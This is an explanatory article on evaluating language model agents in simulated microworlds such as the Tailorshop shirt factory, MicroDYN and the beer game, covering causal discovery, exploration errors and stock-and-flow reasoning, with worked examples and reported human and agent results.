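# Testing language model agents in simulated worlds with delayed side effects

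## Microworlds and the agents tested in them

A microworld is a small computer simulation of interacting variables, such as a town, a factory or a supply chain, that a person or agent manages over many steps. Psychologists have watched people manage microworlds since the 1970s. Since 2025, researchers have set similar tasks for language model agents, which are language models that use tools over repeated turns, usually with notes or another form of memory. Both kinds of study test whether a person or agent can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves and keep it in good order when actions may have delayed effects in unexpected places.

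### One month in the Tailorshop

The Tailorshop is a simulated shirt factory that the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner designed in the early 1980s. The player runs it for 12 simulated months. The version in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* (Danner, Hagemann and colleagues, 2011) has 24 variables, of which the player sees 21 and sets 12 directly. Players are told to make the company worth as much as possible. Other versions differ slightly. The one in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) has 27 variables, of which the player sets 10.

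Each month begins with a screen showing the bank account, shirts sold, shirts in stock, raw material, workers, machines and other figures, with arrows marking those that rose or fell since the month before. The player sets a shirt price, orders material, hires or fires workers, and decides on wages, social benefits, advertising, machine maintenance, delivery vans and the site of the shop. The program then computes the next month all at once and shows the results but not the equations.

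Sager, Barth and colleagues published those equations and the starting values in *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, so anyone can calculate a month by hand. The player starts with ten machines, eight workers, 81 shirts in stock, raw material for 16 more and about 165,800 money units. If each worker gets 1,125 in wages and no social benefits, the eight workers can make about 379 shirts, and two machines stand idle. Making those shirts takes 363 more units of material, at 4 each. At a price of 50, customers will buy up to 460 shirts, which is almost exactly the shop's old stock and new production combined. After spending 3,000 on advertising, 2,767 on maintenance and smaller amounts on one van, a suburban site and storage, the player ends the month with about 4,900 more in the account, before interest.

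Suppose the player now raises wages by 100. The raise costs 800, and happier workers can make 33 more shirts, but only if the player has also ordered 33 more units of material. Nobody buys the extra shirts at 50, so they go into storage or the player cuts the price to about 47 to sell them, which adds less than 200 in sales. The player therefore has to consider material, storage and price when setting wages, and with these numbers the raise loses money.

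Advertising works differently because it affects customers' interest first and sales later. Spending another 1,000 on it this month sells no more shirts this month, but it allows about 69 more sales next month at the same price, if the factory has the shirts.

Maintenance is the trickier case. Machines lose a tenth of their capacity every month, and keeping it level costs 2,767 in the opening position. A player short of cash can skip the payment without changing this month's output, but next month the same eight workers make about 38 fewer shirts. This is a delayed side effect, a change outside the aim of an action (here, saving money) that becomes visible only some steps later.

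A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. The shirts in storage are a stock, with production as the inflow and sales as the outflow. If the company makes more shirts than it sells in one month, the extra shirts are still in storage when the next month begins.

The program does not model the shirt trade faithfully. It caps the effect of advertising on demand but not the effect of vans, so a player who kept buying vans could raise demand without limit. Sager and colleagues had to hold the number of vans fixed before they could compute sensible best strategies. A microworld follows its code even where the code is unrealistic, so anyone who builds a test on one has to know the code in this detail.

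### Five features

Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, list five features that make a system complex in the sense psychologists use. The Tailorshop has all five to some degree.

The Tailorshop has more variables than a player can comfortably attend to at once, and they are connected, so the player cannot adjust one without affecting others. *Predicting Complex Problem Solving Performance in the Tailorshop Scenario* (Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni, 2024) maps these links as arrows, with as many as fifteen running into a single variable.

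The third feature is own dynamics, meaning change that happens without any action by the decision maker. Machine wear is one example. The price of raw material is another: it doubles from about 4.1 to 8.3 between the second and the third month, whatever the player does. (The program draws such prices from a random number generator, but with a fixed starting point, so every player meets the same ones.)

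Danner and colleagues' version also never shows three of the variables on the screen, and the player has to guess all the links between variables.

Conflicting goals are the weakest of the five features in this world because the player has only one official aim. The conflicts are between subgoals, such as keeping cash and maintaining machines, or charging a high price and selling all the stock. A simulated mayor faces harder conflicts, being responsible for housing, jobs and the town's budget together. Süß and Kretzschmar add vagueness as a sixth feature, because the player may first have to decide what a goal such as "run the town well" means. This vagueness is realistic, but it makes the player's performance harder to score.

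### Two research traditions

Two lines of psychological research led to such tasks. One was dynamic decision making, the study of linked decisions in a situation that changes both by itself and through earlier decisions. The psychologist Ward Edwards set out the idea in 1962, before there were microworlds to test it in. Ordinary decision experiments keep the world fixed while the subject thinks. Edwards was interested in worlds that change while the decision maker is still collecting information about them, which he said made the theory "so difficult and so much fun". Later researchers in this field included Berndt Brehmer, who had people command simulated fire-fighting units, John Sterman, who had them order stock along a supply chain, and Cleotilde Gonzalez, who studied how people learn such tasks from experience.

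Complex problem solving is the mainly German research tradition that studies how people handle opaque, changing systems with several goals. Dörner and colleagues started it in the mid-1970s, partly out of disappointment with an early computer program, the General Problem Solver. Its makers meant it to solve every kind of problem, but it worked only on those with clear rules and a precisely described goal, which real problems seldom have. Heidelberg University divides the tradition into two schools. Researchers in Bamberg, around Dörner, studied how differences between people, such as in intelligence or self-esteem, affect problem solving. Researchers in Heidelberg, around Joachim Funke, studied what makes a system hard by varying properties such as the length of a delay or the number of side effects. The Heidelberg approach is probably more useful for someone building a test for agents, because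 the builder controls the system and can change one property at a time.

The border between the traditions was never strict. Danner and colleagues cite definitions from both, and the Tailorshop satisfies either.

According to Dörner and Funke, researchers at first competed to build ever larger worlds. The Tailorshop had about 20 variables. Moro, in which the player is an engineer in a developing country, had about 60. Lohhausen had more than 2,000. Its player became what Funke calls an "omnipotent mayor" and governed a small town for ten simulated years, which took ten hours at the computer. The field's best-known accounts of people losing control of a system come from Lohhausen.

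Because complexity has no natural upper limit, some researchers then asked how small a system can be and still count as complex. This led to the minimal complex system, a simulated system used as a short test item, often with three inputs and three outputs. In MicroDYN, one family of such items, the test taker has about three minutes to explore each one. The small format suited the 2012 round of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, which needed many items and had to fit into a school timetable. Its designers asked pupils to work out how to use simulated ticket machines and MP3 players. Dörner and Funke doubt that operating a ticket machine has much in common with governing a town. Their doubt concerns validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it.

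### Agents in the manager's seat

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program, usually called a harness, that runs a loop. The harness gives the model an observation, such as this week's sales figures. The model reasons about it in writing and then produces a tool call, a structured request such as "set the price to 50" or "list last month's cancellations". The harness carries out the request and returns the result as the next observation. Many harnesses also let the model write notes for later use, because a long run produces more text than the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the abilities that make agents useful, such as changing their surroundings and adapting as they go, also make them harder to evaluate.

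In the microworld of *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with no customers and $1 million, and the agent's score is the cash left at the end. If cash drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, advertising, research, customer support and negotiating with large clients. It can also write programs to combine these tools or to search a business database of 19 tables.

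The simulation has all five features. Each customer has a highest acceptable price and a lowest acceptable quality, which the agent can't see and has to infer from cancellations, complaints and a simulated social media feed. Competitors improve their products, and customers' tastes drift. Most costs come immediately, while the revenue or reputational damage from a decision may take weeks to appear.

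The agent differs most from a human player in its memory. Someone who plays the Tailorshop for most of an hour remembers what happened in March. Chen and colleagues found in early runs that ready-made harnesses did not manage the model's limited text window reliably over 500 days, so they wrote their own. At the start of each simulated week, their harness clears the record of everything the agent has done and keeps only the standing instructions and one memory file, which the agent can edit. If the agent suspects in week ten that a competitor is about to move and does not write that down, it loses the suspicion when week eleven starts. It could work it out again from the database, but only if it thought to look. A score in such a test therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

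*STOCKTAKE* (2026) is a smaller world in which an agent reorders imported goods for 26 weeks. Six hidden processes produce noisy signs on a weekly dashboard. The processes follow a fixed script that the agent's actions cannot alter, so every agent faces the same sequence of hidden problems. The benchmark also includes a reference policy, a fixed rule or computed strategy run in the same world as a point of comparison for agents' scores. In *STOCKTAKE*, this is a statistical procedure that receives exactly the same figures as the agent. It is meant to isolate the knowing-doing gap, the difference between stating a correct diagnosis and taking the action it calls for.

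### Why a run has no answer key

Most tests of language models are sets of questions with known answers, where a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. A short coding task is closer to a microworld, since the agent takes several steps, reads files and tries things out. But the goal is clear, feedback comes quickly, and automatic checks at the end either pass or fail.

In a microworld, the agent's earlier choices shape the evidence it sees later. If a Tailorshop player forgets to order raw material in the first month, the factory makes 16 shirts and the shop sells 97, nearly all of them old stock. A fully supplied factory charging about 95 a shirt would have reported the same sales. A player who looks only at that figure may decide that the price is too high and cut it, and the second month's results will then reflect that mistaken change. By the sixth month, two players who started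 from identical screens are managing companies in different conditions, so comparing their decisions that month requires knowing what each had seen. To test whether an agent has noticed a particular mechanism, designers can use matched worlds, which are two versions of a simulation that look identical at the start but differ in one hidden mechanism.

An examiner also cannot judge a single step by its immediate result, so a monthly record of profit can make good decisions look bad. Buying machines early lowers the company's value, because machines lose value over time, but it may still be the best decision. Sager and colleagues compare the task to swinging a pendulum with a hair dryer, where blowing constantly in the desired direction works less well than letting the pendulum swing back to gather momentum.

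To remedy this, they take the company as the player left it after each month and compute the best final result still within reach. If that figure is lower after April than after March, April's decisions caused the drop. This is about as close to an answer key as the Tailorshop gets, but it has limits. It scores a whole month's decisions together, so it takes further analysis to tell whether the price or the hiring did the harm. It also assumes the player would play perfectly from then on.

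Finding the best possible answer also takes a lot of time and memory. A solver that guarantees it needed about three seconds when one month of the game remained. With two months remaining, it ran for seven hours and exhausted the computer's memory, so Sager and colleagues used methods that find good solutions without proving them best for the full set of games. CEO-BENCH, with its random events and 500 days of decisions, is a far larger problem than the shirt factory game with two months remaining.

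## Working out how hidden variables are connected

Someone running an unfamiliar microworld sees figures change from step to step and has to work out which ones affect which. The Tailorshop is a poor place to learn how to do this because it has many irregular equations. Many smaller microworlds follow a single rule that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Two equations

The rule is:

next state = A × current state + B × inputs

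The state is the list of output variables, which the player watches and tries to steer. The inputs are the variables the player sets. A and B are tables of numbers that give the strength of each effect. Each number in A gives how strongly one output's current value affects an output's next value, and B does the same for the inputs. The diagonal of A contains the own dynamics, meaning the effect of each output on its own next value. When the player does nothing, an output with a diagonal entry of 1 stays where it is, one with 0.9 loses a tenth of its value every step, and one with 1.1 grows by a tenth.

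Take a system with two outputs and two inputs, where the prime marks the value one step later:

y1' = y1 + 2u1

y2' = 0.9y2 + 3u2 − 0.5u1

The player doesn't know these equations. The system starts at y1 = 10 and y2 = 20, or (10, 20) for short.

Suppose the player begins by setting u1 to 2 and u2 to 1 together. The first output rises to 14. The second output, y2, stays at exactly 20 because it loses 2 through its own decay and 1 through u1, and gains 3 through u2. The player could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that neither input affects y2.

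Changing only u1 avoids this confusion but leads to another. With u1 = 2, y2 falls from 20 to 17. A player who assumes y2 doesn't change on its own will attribute the whole drop of 3 to u1 and think the side effect is three times as strong as it is.

The remedy is to take a step with no input first. That gives (10, 18), which shows that y2 falls even without input. A step with u1 = 2 then gives (14, 15.2). Of the 2.8 drop in y2, 1.8 is its own decay (a tenth of 18) and 1.0 is the side effect of u1, or 0.5 per unit.

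One step without input still leaves a question open. The player has seen y2 drop from 20 to 18 and has assumed that it decays by a tenth. But y1 could be draining it instead, with each unit of y1 taking 0.2 from y2 every step. The second equation would then be y2' = y2 − 0.2y1 + 3u2 − 0.5u1. The two systems behave almost identically until the player has raised y1 and waited:

| Step | Input | y1 | y2 if it decays by itself | y2 if y1 drains it |
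|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | none | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | u1 = 2 | 14 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| 3 | none | 14 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| 4 | none | 14 | 12.3 | 9.4 |

These are a small example of matched worlds. A player who stops exploring after the second step would probably attribute the 0.2 difference to rounding, if they noticed it.

Psychologists call the tactic of changing a single input VOTAT, for "vary one thing at a time". PULSE means setting an input, returning all inputs to zero and watching what follows. Both suit a person doing sums in their head, but someone with a computer needs neither. In a system with three inputs and three outputs, each equation has six unknown numbers, so six sufficiently varied steps determine them all, even if every input changes at every step. Many agents can write and run code, so a test that counts one-at-a-time changes as the mark of good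 exploration would penalise an agent that changes every input at once and solves the equations.

VOTAT is also less reliable in less regular worlds. In a linear system (one that follows the rule above), an input has the same effect whatever the values of the other variables. In the Tailorshop, however, raising wages produces no extra shirts without extra material. A player who changes only wages may therefore wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

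### How MicroDYN works

MicroDYN turns systems of this kind into test items with a cover story, such as how different training schedules affect a handball team. In the version used in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2017), the test taker spends three minutes exploring the system by repeatedly setting the inputs, pressing a button and seeing how the outputs change. They enter what they have learned as arrows in a causal diagram at the bottom of the screen. The diagram for the example above would have arrows from u1 to both outputs, from u2 to y2, and from y2 to itself. A diagram earns two points if it has no errors and one point if it has one error.

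In the control phase, the program sets a target for each output, and the test taker has 90 seconds and at most four steps to reach them all. Hitting every target to within 1 earns two points, and hitting only some earns one. If the example system stood at (10, 20) and the targets were 14 and 20, the right move would be u1 = 2 and u2 = 1. This is the same move that misled the player who began with it. To stay at the targets, the player then has to add two thirds of a unit of u2 at each step, because y2 keeps losing 2 per step.

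The program shows the true diagram during the control phase, so people who explored the system badly can still show that they can control it. This design is useful for testing agents too, because it separates failing to find out how a system works from failing to use that knowledge.

MicroDYN items leave out a good deal, as Schoppek and Fischer pointed out in an earlier paper, *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?* (2015). In most items the outputs don't affect one another. One early study used no items with own dynamics at all, and in two later ones the share was 64% and 42%. On an item without own dynamics, a step with no input shows nothing, so people can do well without ever making one. (Whether MicroDYN is a valid measure of complex problem solving is a separate dispute.)

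### What people carry from one system to another

The 2017 experiment tested whether practice on one hidden system helps with a different one. Schoppek and Fischer paired MicroDYN with Dynamis2, a harder task of their own that also uses linear equations. In one Dynamis2 scenario, the player gives three medicines to control the levels of three made-up substances in the blood. The program updates every second whether or not the player acts. One substance, Muron, follows the equation Muron' = 0.1 × Muron + 2 × medicine A, where Muron' is the level after the next update, so it almost vanishes within seconds unless the player keeps up the dose. Holding it at 100 takes a steady dose of 45. Each run lasts 250 seconds, and players get one run to explore freely, then two to reach and hold a target.

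Schoppek and Fischer randomly assigned 165 students in Heidelberg and Bayreuth to four groups of about 40, and kept 162 of them in the analysis. Each group had two sessions, two days apart. Two groups did the same kind of task in both sessions, one did MicroDYN and then Dynamis2, and one did them in the opposite order.

Practice on MicroDYN helped with Dynamis2. On a scale centred on zero, people new to both tasks averaged −0.21 on Dynamis2, people who had practised on MicroDYN averaged −0.03, and people who had practised on Dynamis2 itself averaged 0.24. Practice on MicroDYN therefore raised scores by 0.18 points, 40% of the 0.45-point gain from practice on Dynamis2. Practice on Dynamis2 had no detectable benefit for MicroDYN, where people who had done Dynamis2 first scored 6.75 out of 12 and people with no prior practice scored 6.90.

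Schoppek and Fischer had predicted this asymmetry because Dynamis2 requires people to watch, analyse and plan at once, which leaves little attention for learning a method they could use elsewhere. They cite work by Vollmeyer and colleagues that also found poorer transfer from more complex practice problems.

They had also predicted, wrongly, that VOTAT would explain the benefit. People who had practised on MicroDYN did use VOTAT slightly more in Dynamis2 (for 89% of the inputs, against 82% for the unpractised group), but using it in MicroDYN was not reliably associated with doing well in Dynamis2 later. That may be because nearly everyone was already using it. The groups differed more in their use of PULSE, which means setting all inputs to zero and waiting. The practised group did this about five times during exploration, and the unpractised group about twice. Those who had used PULSE more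 in MicroDYN also did better in Dynamis2 (a correlation of 0.46).

Schoppek and Fischer looked at PULSE only after seeing the data, and the basic transfer effect was modest and passed a one-sided statistical test. Still, the explanation fits the tasks. Every Dynamis2 scenario had own dynamics, and waiting is how one sees them. People seem to find it natural to change one thing and see what happens, and less natural to change nothing. A test for agents should therefore include own dynamics and record how often the agent makes a step without input. (Some participants also steered well after drawing poor diagrams, so the diagram can't stand in for the control score.)

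### Agents that experiment, and agents that don't

A literature search in December 2026 found no published test of a language model agent on MicroDYN, the Tailorshop or the sugar factory task, in which the player sets the size of a workforce to reach a target output. This is surprising, because a MicroDYN item takes only a few lines of code and human results are available for comparison.

The closest work is probably *mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which places agents in 25 interactive psychology tasks, including memory tests, gambling tasks and bargaining games. Most earlier studies showed a model the record of a human participant's session and asked it for the next choice. Cao and colleagues object that this returns the model to the human's path after every choice, so its mistakes never have consequences later in the task. In their version, the agent's choices determine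 what it sees next. They use neural networks trained on real participants' choices to score how human-like the agent's behaviour is. Giving agents a memory raised these scores, but mainly by making their choices more predictable. The results therefore bear more on whether agents behave like people than on whether they can work out a hidden system.

The best recent evidence on how well agents work out causal connections comes from *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on hidden linear systems. The agent sees a list of variables with random names and one outcome. It has a budget for observing the system or running experiments, and must then name the variables that directly affect the outcome and estimate how strongly each one does.

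The hard part is separating direct effects from indirect ones. If one variable raises a second, and the second raises the outcome, then changing the first changes the outcome indirectly. In a microworld that runs in steps, timing distinguishes the two kinds of effect, because the indirect effect arrives a step later. The systems in *Causal Discovery Bench* do not change on their own or run in steps, so all effects arrive together. The agent has to hold the other variables fixed while it changes one, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment.

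In a comparison of six models on the same 15 systems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per system and the other four ran at most one. Yet the failing models could often interpret good evidence. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from controlled experiments, it found exactly the right variables in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free, it did so in 9. Across all runs, 94.5% of the errors they could trace arose before the agent had evidence good enough to settle the question.

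Giving the agent 125 times the budget raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes at that budget and in none at smaller budgets. It tested more variables in the same careless way. A written five-step procedure was more effective at getting models to run controlled experiments. Three models that had run none began to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per system, and they solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems.

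By late 2026, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, needed no such help. It ran controlled experiments unprompted and solved 100%. Two other models also experimented unprompted but solved only 60% and 53%, so experimenting isn't enough by itself. A textbook statistical procedure that Liu and colleagues used as a reference policy found the right variables in 299 of 300 trials on the standard budget, so these systems are not hard for someone who knows how to experiment.

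Giving the agent basic statistical tools confirmed that there is more than one way to explore well. With the ordinary budget, the agent with tools did better than the agent without them did with 125 times that budget. It still ran hardly any controlled experiments, because the tools let it work out the links from observations that used little of the budget. Liu and colleagues' measure for tracing errors counts a variable settled this way as never tested, so they also judged these runs by their final answers, which is sensible for any test in which agents can calculate.

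### Larger systems and early stopping

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse in larger systems because it left more of the system unexplored, not because it judged the evidence less well. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of variables from 6 to 18, the average number it left unsettled rose from 4.6 to 8.5. Among the variables it did settle, it found nearly the same share of true causes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, found a related problem in systems of only three to seven variables. Their agents study one imaginary crystal and then forecast the frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. They must also write down the links they believe exist between the variables. On six-variable systems, GPT-5.2 got 92% of forecasts right when it could only read earlier measurements, but its diagrams of these links scored only 0.47, where 1 means it found every real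 link and invented none. When it could also intervene, it got 80% of forecasts right and its diagrams scored 0.80.

A manager needs a diagram of causal links more than a forecast. If two variables rise and fall together, the manager can predict one from the other, but predicting the effect of changing one requires knowing how they are causally linked. A test that scores only forecasts will therefore overestimate what an agent knows.

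The agents in *CausaLab* also left about half of their allowed experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. In failed runs, the final theory often contradicted data the agent had already collected. Having the agent check its theory against those data before answering raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. A longer exploration phase would have helped less, since the agents weren't running all the experiments they already had.

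An agent can also use up its steps without learning from them. Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which the positions of some parts determine whether others can move. Theirs had four parts with two positions each. A robot arm carried out the choices of OpenAI's o1 model, which had 20 moves to free the last part. The model succeeded in 80% of trials, while a simple strategy modelled on how people solve such boxes always succeeded.

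Oddly, o1 was slowest when it received a perfect written description of the positions. It took 15 moves to reach its 80% success rate, compared with 11 when it read the positions from ordinary photographs, which it often misread. Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping, so in a simulated lockbox they gave GPT-4o false reports of what its last move had done, at rates from 0 to 60%. GPT-4o solved 23% of the puzzles when all the reports were true and nearly three times as many when 40% were false.

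This is probably because the model got stuck in loops. With truthful reports, about 80% of trials contained a sequence of three or more moves that the model repeated later. When a part doesn't move, the next observation looks the same as the last one, and the model tends to respond the same way. A false report breaks the pattern. The robot experiment had only ten trials for each kind of input, and both models were already old in 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. But they are a good reason to record repeated sequences of moves, because the success rates in the simulation alone would have suggested that GPT-4o reasons better from false reports.

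### Exploring while the world changes

A business has to keep earning while it learns, and conditions may change before it has finished learning. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) contains three tasks built around this problem, each lasting 100 periods. The agent can write notes that carry over between periods.

In the procurement task, the agent buys bundles of equipment within a budget. It learns only how many workers its purchases would support, and from that it has to infer how effective each product is. In the scheduling task, it assigns workers to jobs without knowing anyone's preferences. After each attempt, it learns of one or more worker-job pairs in which each prefers the other to its assigned match. In the pricing task, it sets prices and sees sales and profits while customers' sensitivity to price drifts steadily or rises and falls in a cycle.

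Only the pricing task changes on its own, so its score is the profit over the last 50 periods as a share of the best possible profit. To score well, the agent has to learn the pattern and then keep adjusting to it. In procurement, one excellent purchase plan is enough for a perfect score. Because Fish and colleagues can compute the best price in every period, they can tell when a task has become too easy to distinguish good models.

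The eight models tested were released between May 2024 and November 2025. On the hardest versions, scores rose with release date by about 41 percentage points a year in procurement and 50 in scheduling, but only 18 in pricing. Pricing scores may have risen more slowly because its market changes, although the tasks differ in other ways too. By the end of the period, procurement was almost solved, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview scoring 99.6 out of 100 on the hardest version, which involves 100 products.

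A low score in such a task doesn't show whether the agent explored too little or failed to use what it had found. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, separated these failures by judging each move. Their agents walk around a grid looking for tasks, some of which they can complete only after finishing others. If the agent can't complete anything yet, it should head for unvisited squares, and a wasted move counts as an exploration error. If it has found the final task and met its conditions, it should go straight there, and a wasted move counts as an exploitation error. When both courses are reasonable, a wasted move counts as both. A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square or if the agent keeps going back over squares it has already visited. This avoids having to choose a single best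 route.

Across 13 models, the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of the design, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. When the harness supplied an organised record of visited squares and open tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05, so much of what looked like poor exploration was poor record-keeping. A microworld test should therefore run the same model with and without such a record before attributing its failures to poor exploration.

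Task names also affect how well agents do. Park and colleagues normally label tasks with meaningless symbols. When they named the tasks after steps in cooking pasta instead, GPT-4.1 succeeded about three times as often, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did no better and explored less well. A simulated shirt factory gives an agent similar hints, since anyone can guess that advertising raises demand. Meaningless names are therefore safer for measuring how well an agent discovers links.

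All of these results go out of date quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. This test, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments with no stated rules or goals. The score in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions an agent needs on first exposure with a human baseline, including the actions spent learning the rules. At launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, in ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

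The models in *EconEvals* and the lockbox experiments predate this jump, so the newest agents may not share their weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether they do, because a single count of actions doesn't separate faster learning from better execution. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on a few dozen MicroDYN items whose variables also change on their own would be an inexpensive way to find out.

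## Delays and accumulation

An agent can draw every arrow in a causal diagram correctly and still run the system badly. The diagram shows that production adds to the stock of shirts, but not how many shirts are already in stock or how many more will arrive from an order the agent placed last month. People find it hard to keep track of either number, and so far many agents do too.

### The bathtub problem

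A bathtub is the standard example of a stock with one inflow and one outflow. The water level rises whenever more comes in than drains out, even if the inflow is falling. Suppose a tub holds 50 litres and drains 10 litres a minute while someone slowly closes the tap, so that 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8 litres flow in over five minutes. At the end of each minute, the tub holds 56, 60, 62, 62 and 60 litres. The inflow falls the whole time, but the water level doesn't drop until the fifth minute.

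In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed MIT graduate students graphs of the inflow and outflow of a bathtub and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. Only 36% answered correctly, according to Gonzalez and Dutt in *Learning to Control a Dynamic Task*.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, investigated why people misjudge accumulation. For their main problem, they gave 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT and all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all the students could read the graph, with 96% finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most left. But only 44% found the minute when the store was fullest, and 31% the minute when it was emptiest.

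Neither answer requires arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13. It is emptiest at the end, because the area between the two curves after minute 13 is twice the area before it. Cronin and colleagues asked 12 support staff at MIT's business school which area was larger, and all 12 got it right. The most common wrong answer for the fullest minute, chosen by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when the number entering exceeded the number leaving by the most. Another 17% thought the graph didn't contain the answer.

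Cronin and colleagues then tested other obvious explanations for the error. They shortened the graph to 12 minutes, displayed the data differently, used familiar settings, gave people a reason to try hard and prompted them to recall what they knew about stocks, but the error persisted. They concluded that many people rely on a "correlation heuristic", a rule of thumb that a stock should follow the same pattern as its flows. Someone using it would expect the national debt to fall when the government cuts its deficit, although the debt keeps growing until the deficit is gone.

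People often misjudge how a stock changes even after the principle is explained to them. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, took 63 people step by step through two practice problems and pointed out when the inflow was larger than the outflow, but 38% drew the stock wrongly in both. Most of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the flows. Comparing two examples helped more when their stocks rose and fell in the same pattern as the department store's. About 66% of the people who had compared such examples then identified the minute when the store was fullest, against about 42% of those whose examples had a different shape.

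### Running the tank

Gonzalez and Dutt had people control a tank instead of answering questions about one. Water flows in at a rate the player can't control, and in each of 100 periods the player adds or drains water to keep the level at 4 gallons. The player learns how much flowed in only when the period ends.

The level averaged 4.3 gallons when the inflow rose steadily and 5.9 gallons when it fell steadily, although the total inflow was the same. People got better with practice in both cases. In a second experiment, with curved inflows, the level was again higher when the inflow was falling, but only for the first 50 periods.

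People can apparently learn to control the water level in a tank even if many of them would answer a question about it incorrectly. They can see the level, so they don't have to predict it, and if it's too high they can drain some water and it drops at once. The two kinds of study used different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a test builder shouldn't treat an agent's answers to stock-and-flow questions as evidence of whether it can manage a stock.

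A language model's overall score on a written test can also hide weakness at working out how a stock changes from its flows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek the exams from a course on modelling stocks, flows and feedback. Yücel, who taught the course, graded the models by the same standard as the 28 students. ChatGPT and Gemini beat the class average on both exams. But on the midterm question about drawing a stock from its flows, the three models scored 80, 60 and 13 out of 100, while the students averaged 91.

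This result probably has a different cause from the human error it resembles. The models tended to describe the curve in words when the question asked for a drawing, and most of their descriptions were reasonable. Asking for the level in each period as a list of numbers would avoid this problem. The same simulation could then let the agent control the inflow, so that the question and the control task test the same stock.

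### The beer game

Watching the level and correcting it works less well when corrections take weeks to arrive. Management teachers have used the beer game since the 1960s to show this. Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they receive an order from the player below them, ship what they can, and decide how much to order from the player above or, at the factory, how much to produce. They can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks, and orders also take time to arrive. Players pay for every case of beer in stock and pay more, usually twice as much, for every case they owe.

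In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. That single change usually causes large swings in orders, which get larger from the retailer up to the factory. Researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect.

Sterman proposed a rule to describe how players order:

order = max(0, L + α(S* − S + β(SL* − SL)))

- L is the weekly demand the player expects.
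- S is the player's stock minus any cases owed, and S* is the stock the player wants.
- SL is the supply line, meaning cases ordered that haven't arrived yet, and SL* is the supply line the player wants.
- α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up in one week.
- β is the weight the player gives to cases on order compared with cases in stock.

The player orders what they expect to sell, plus part of what they think is missing. The order can't go below zero because players can't send beer back.

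Suppose a player expects to sell 4 cases a week (L = 4), makes up half of any shortfall (α = 0.5) and wants 12 cases in stock and 12 on order. The player has 4 in stock and 20 on order. If the player counts goods on order fully (β = 1), the 8 missing from stock and the 8 extra on order cancel out, and the order is 4 + 0.5(8 − 8) = 4 cases. If the player ignores goods on order (β = 0), the order is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 cases.

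Four extra cases may not seem like much. But suppose both players keep to their rules while customers go on buying exactly 4 cases a week. The 20 cases on order arrive as 4, 8 and 8 over the next three weeks, and new orders queue behind them:

| Week | Stock if β = 1 | Order if β = 1 | Stock if β = 0 | Order if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
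| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

In week 4 both players have exactly the stock they want, and both order 4 cases. But the player who ignored the supply line has 22 more cases on the way. That player stops ordering, sells down the surplus and is almost out of beer by week 14, when the cycle starts again with an even bigger order. The supplier sees only these orders, so demand seems to swing between 0 and 9.

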